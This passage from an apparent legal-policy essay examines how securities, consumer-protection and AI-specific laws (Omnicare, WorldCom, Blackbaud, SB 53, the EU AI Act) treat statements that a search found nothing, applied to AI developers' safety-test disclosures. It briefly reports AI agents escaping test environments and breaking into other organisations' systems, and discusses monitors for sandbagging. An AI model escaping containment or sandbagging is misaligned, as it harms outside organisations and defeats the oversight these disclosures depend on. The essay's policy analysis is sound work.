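A company does not have to report every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's view, even if it later proves right. Courts must also read an opinion together with the warnings around it. Investors who sue must identify a specific omitted fact about what the company knew or how it investigated. The pension funds pointed to a lawyer's warning that one contract carried "a heightened risk", and the Court sent the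 case back for the lower courts to consider whether omitting the warning made Omnicare's opinion misleading.

Suppose an AI developer writes in a registration statement, "We believe our model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon," when its staff have only asked the public version 20 questions, all of which it refused. Even if they sincerely believe the statement, the developer could be liable under *Omnicare* for not mentioning how little it did, because an investor would expect a more serious test. "We found no indication that our model can help" is a statement of fact about a search, and it could mislead investors through the same omission.

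Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority read too much into the words "we believe". He wrote that a director might reasonably rely on experience or industry practice without a legal investigation. He accepted that people can expect more from an expert speaking on their own subject, such as a jeweller valuing a diamond. A developer describing its own model is more like the jeweller than like a director giving a view on the law, so even Scalia's narrower approach might not help it much.

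Lower courts have been cautious about requiring companies to disclose doubts about their tests. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors sued a drug maker for expressing optimism about a new drug without revealing that US regulators were concerned about the design of its trials. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, partly because sophisticated investors would know that regulators and drug makers discuss such concerns.

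### Half-truths and silence

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored fuel oil. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), according to Justia, the investment firm Moab complained that Macquarie had concealed how an international shipping rule, IMO 2020, would affect that business. Moab argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to discuss the effect, and that saying nothing was therefore fraud.

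The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court wrote that half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information" (quoted by JD Supra). In the Court's example, a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake has made a pure omission, while one who tells them he had dessert has told a half-truth.

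Companies can still face legal consequences for staying silent. According to the summary of Sotomayor's opinion in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, the SEC can still punish companies that break its disclosure rules. Section 11 also covers a registration statement that leaves out something the rules require. But where no rule requires a company to speak, the decision gives it a reason to stay quiet. A developer that has never tested for a danger may be legally safer saying nothing about it than saying it has seen no sign of it.

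### Warning signs and accountants' letters

From early 2001, executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom hid operating costs by recording them as investments, including $771 million in the first quarter. When WorldCom corrected its accounts, its net worth for the period fell from about $50 billion to about minus $20 billion. Investors who had bought its bonds in 2000 and 2001 sued the banks that sold them.

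The banks argued that they had investigated reasonably and were entitled to rely on WorldCom's audited accounts and, for the unaudited quarterly figures, on comfort letters from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Judge Cote (2004), in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, refused to accept this defence without a trial. She wrote that a comfort letter would be "important evidence" of a reasonable investigation but could not establish the defence by itself. Banks can usually rely on an audit unless warning signs give them reason to doubt it.

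WorldCom reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue on line costs, its largest operating expense, than AT&T or Sprint did. In such a competitive industry, a jury could decide that this was a warning sign and that a careful person would have asked why. The huge personal debts of WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, gave him a motive to inflate the share price, but they were not enough of a warning because the banks had no reason to think he would commit fraud.

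A simple probability calculation supports Cote's treatment of warning signs. Suppose an accountant's limited work would catch 40% of serious misstatements and never raise a false alarm. If a bank initially sees a 2% chance of a serious misstatement, a letter reporting that nothing was found lowers that chance to 1.2%. If a strange set of costs has already raised the chance to 20%, the same letter lowers it only to 13%, and the bank should keep asking questions.

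The banks also argued that WorldCom's executives had hidden the fraud so well that no reasonable investigation would have found it. Cote ruled that this would not excuse a bank that failed to investigate, because "it can never be known what would have been uncovered". But a bank that investigated reasonably and missed the fraud would have a defence. Citigroup had already settled for about $2.6 billion, and the other banks settled in 2005, so no jury decided whether the banks had investigated reasonably.

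### What "based on my knowledge" protects

In a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, executives vouch for the report and the accounts only "based on my knowledge". If an employee has hidden a fraud well, an executive who honestly knows nothing about it has not lied by signing.

An executive who never evaluated the company's disclosure procedures has no such protection, because the phrase does not come before that claim.

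The Act's criminal penalties also depend on what the executive knew. Someone who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can face 10 years in prison, or 20 if they did so wilfully. The trial of Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was an early test. Several of his finance chiefs admitted taking part in an accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

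Executives may have to repay bonuses even if they did not know about misconduct at their company. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can demand that the chief executive and finance chief repay the bonuses they received in the year after the company first published the wrong figures. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can do this even when someone else committed the misconduct.

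### Companies that denied a wider theft

Blackbaud stores donor information for charities, schools and hospitals. In February 2020 an attacker got into its systems and stayed for more than three months before anyone noticed. Blackbaud paid a ransom of 24 bitcoin, then worth $235,000, for a promise to delete the stolen data, but has not been able to confirm that the attacker deleted it.

The table combines the findings of the SEC (2023) with the account in the *Blackbaud Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

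| Date in 2020 | What Blackbaud said | What its staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The attacker "did not access credit card information, bank account information, or social security numbers" | They had carried out what the FTC called an "exceedingly inadequate investigation" |
| By 31 July | No correction | The attacker had taken bank account and social security numbers |
| August | A quarterly report treated the theft of such data as a hypothetical risk | The same, but they had not told the senior managers responsible for the report |
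| October | It told customers the extent of the theft | |

Blackbaud also told customers in July that they needed to do nothing because "no personal information about your constituents was accessed". According to the FTC, many customers therefore did not warn their donors, who had no way of knowing that they should protect themselves from identity theft.

Blackbaud would have been more accurate if it had written on 16 July, "We have found no evidence so far that the attacker took bank details." But that statement could still have misled customers, who would have assumed that someone had looked properly, and by the end of July it would have been false.

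The SEC found that Blackbaud lacked procedures for getting relevant information to the people who wrote its public reports. It did not accuse senior managers of knowing the truth and hiding it. A company therefore can't protect itself by keeping bad news from whoever signs its reports. Blackbaud paid a $3 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The FTC (2024) later finalized an order requiring the company to delete data it no longer needs, improve its security and stop misrepresenting its security practices. The law firm Perkins Coie described three of the FTC's five claims as novel, so the case may show how far the agency is willing to go rather than what a court would accept.

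The communications company Avaya worded its disclosure more carefully. In a quarterly report in February 2021, it told investors that an attacker had reached a "limited number" of email messages and that there was "no current evidence of unauthorized access to our other internal systems". According to the SEC's October 2024 order, Avaya knew that the attacker had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud file-sharing system. It had also omitted that the attacker was probably working for a foreign state. Avaya paid $1 million, again without admitting or denying the findings.

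A lawyer might argue that a cloud service is not an "internal system", which would make Avaya's sentence literally true. Investors would still have thought the attacker had reached only email. Avaya could have avoided the problem by naming the systems it had checked and reporting what it found in each.

The SEC charged three other companies on the same day. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* explains that Avaya and the email security company Mimecast had described their breaches but left out important details. Vague wording did not protect Unisys and Check Point, which had kept using general warnings that breaches could happen although they knew that one had.

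Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, they thought the agency had relied on details that were not important to investors. All four companies settled, so no court decided who was right.

### What binds AI developers now

AI developers are subject to some laws written for them and some that apply to any company, and they have also made voluntary commitments. The table shows these as of early December 2026.

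| Rule | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Law; the European Commission has had power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
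| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | The Commission, through the Act |
| FTC Act | Law for businesses generally | FTC |
| Securities law | Law for companies that sell securities | SEC, and investors who sue |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No penalty of its own |

#### California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits them from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about whether they follow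 their published safety frameworks.

A developer has not broken these rules if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith alone is not enough. Suppose a developer reports no sign of biological misuse because it honestly believes that its filters cover all its traffic, but it never checked. A court might find that it acted in good faith but unreasonably.

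The law also requires a large developer, before or when it releases a new frontier model, to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can put these in a system card. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed, and keep the full version for five years.

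These duties do not set a minimum quality for the search, so a developer can comply by accurately summarising a weak test. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments and no standards for ensuring that those commitments are good enough.

Legislators also softened the bill before passing it. The amendments included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The National Law Review notes that private citizens cannot sue over a violation.

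OpenAI's defense against an early accusation under SB 53 relied on a null result. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not. If that reading is right, OpenAI's compliance depended on how well it had tested for independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

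#### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish information about their safety practices and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California generally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. New York's attorney general will be able to sue developers that fail to file required reports or make false statements.

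A short deadline can force a developer to report before it has finished looking, as Blackbaud did in its first notice. The developer should then say which records it has checked so far, and correct the report when it learns more.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company could therefore be fined if it told the Commission "we found nothing" in an incomplete answer, even if it had never published that statement.

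The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. For each model, signatories send the Commission a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, what safety margins they allowed and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is more than SB 53 requires, although the public may see only a summary.

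On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to use its new powers to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

#### The FTC

For decades the FTC has required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about their products before making them. How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim could do. A company that says "tests prove" a claim must have tests that prove it.

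The FTC has applied this rule to claims that AI software lacks a fault. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming "zero gender or racial bias" without supporting evidence. The company settled. The FTC had to show only that IntelliVision had no adequate basis for the claim, not how biased the software was.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena seeks evidence and does not establish that a violation occurred.

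#### Securities law and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Once its registration statement takes effect, investors who bought the shares could sue under Section 11 over misleading safety claims in the statement, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. System cards are usually separate documents, but an important falsehood in one could still lead to a claim under Rule 10b-5, which would require investors to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless.

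The banks that sell the shares would also have a reason to examine Anthropic's safety claims, because section 11 makes them liable unless they investigate reasonably. They could not rely on a comfort letter, since accountants may comment only on subjects within their expertise. After the disclosures of 2026, a bank might find it hard to argue that there were no warning signs.

Once the company is listed, its executives will also have to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. If a monitoring team discovers something important to investors, the company will need a reliable way to inform those executives, just as Blackbaud needed one.

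#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made commitments to the US government under an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies may therefore hire auditors before they know what standards the government expects. They will also choose the auditors themselves, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The auditors could still find serious problems, but readers told only that a company "has an outside auditor" would know almost nothing about what the auditor examined.

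A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face no penalty for that alone. If it falsely tells customers that it kept the promise, the FTC could accuse it of deception. California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might also apply.

### Questions no court has decided

No court has yet decided whether a developer misleads readers by reporting a null result from an AI safety test without saying how likely the test was to find the problem. *Omnicare* suggests that this might sometimes be misleading. Suppose a developer knows that its search catches 13% of hidden flaws, and writes only that the search found none. Most readers would probably assume a much higher figure. Investors would have a weaker case if the developer had never measured the rate, because they would have to show that a reasonable reader expected it to have done so.

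Courts would also have to decide who the reasonable reader is. An evaluator who reads "no indication of sandbagging" in a system card may know to ask about the monitor's detection rate, but a hospital buying the model may not, so the sentence might mislead only the hospital. In securities cases, courts take the viewpoint of a reasonable investor, while in consumer cases they consider how the claim would affect the people it is aimed at. Under *Omnicare*, courts must also consider an industry's customs, and AI developers have few settled ones. If reporting standards such as STREAM become common, a developer that ignores them without saying so will be easier to sue.

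The meaning of "reasonable under the circumstances" in SB 53 is also unsettled. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) states that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A court might therefore expect a more thorough search before a claim about biological weapons than before one about a lesser danger. It might also follow Cote and ask how well the developer investigated, regardless of whether a better search would have found anything.

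It is also unclear when a developer must correct an old statement. *SEC Settles Ransomware Disclosure Charges for $3 Million*, by Borgia, Sisto and Park, explains that the SEC faulted Blackbaud for leaving a statement on its website after staff had learned it was wrong. But "we searched and found three incidents" stays true after someone finds a fourth. A court would have to decide whether readers take it as a continuing statement that there were only three. The National Law Review points out that *Macquarie* did not settle when an omission makes a statement misleading.

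Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers testing before a model's release. If they are right, a developer's worst incidents could happen at a stage the European Commission cannot regulate.

### Better searches or vaguer words

Omnicare warned the Supreme Court that companies would stop giving opinions if investors could sue over the work behind them. The Court doubted this because companies want to sell things, which gives them a reason to keep giving opinions, and they can avoid liability by explaining the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. The Court added that discouraging misleading opinions would be "all to the good".

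That reasoning only partly applies to AI developers. They want to tell customers that their models are safe, but have less reason to discuss the possibility of a catastrophe. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* predicted that the ban on misleading statements would lead companies to avoid the subject. Large developers can't avoid it entirely, because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their assessments. But they can keep the summaries brief, and their staff can say less in interviews and blog posts, where outsiders sometimes learn more.

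*Omnicare* may also encourage companies to be vague. The Court observed that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more detailed investigation than "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand", so a company that has counted nothing takes less legal risk with the second. A developer with a weak test might likewise prefer "no significant concerns" to "no successes in 1,200 attempts". The cases against Unisys and Check Point limit this somewhat, but both companies knew about an actual breach, and a developer that has not looked closely enough to find a problem would be harder to charge.

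The small penalties in state law give developers little financial reason to search better. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which a company just above the law's threshold for a large developer, $500 million in annual revenue, takes in every 18 hours or so. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit of an AI company would cost $1 million or more, so avoiding one maximum penalty would at best cover the audit. A developer could lose much more under the EU AI Act, or in a lawsuit by investors if it is a listed company.

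The law probably does more to improve how developers describe their searches than how they search. A developer that states what it searched and what it left out is in a strong position under *Omnicare*, even if it left out a great deal. Cote's approach goes further, because a bank that did not investigate reasonably loses its defence, even if it was candid about that. California could move in the same direction by defining what makes a statement of absence "reasonable". For example, it could protect a developer that had measured its detection rate with planted cases, published the figure and promptly corrected the statement when it learned of a gap. A developer that chose vaguer words would lose that protection.
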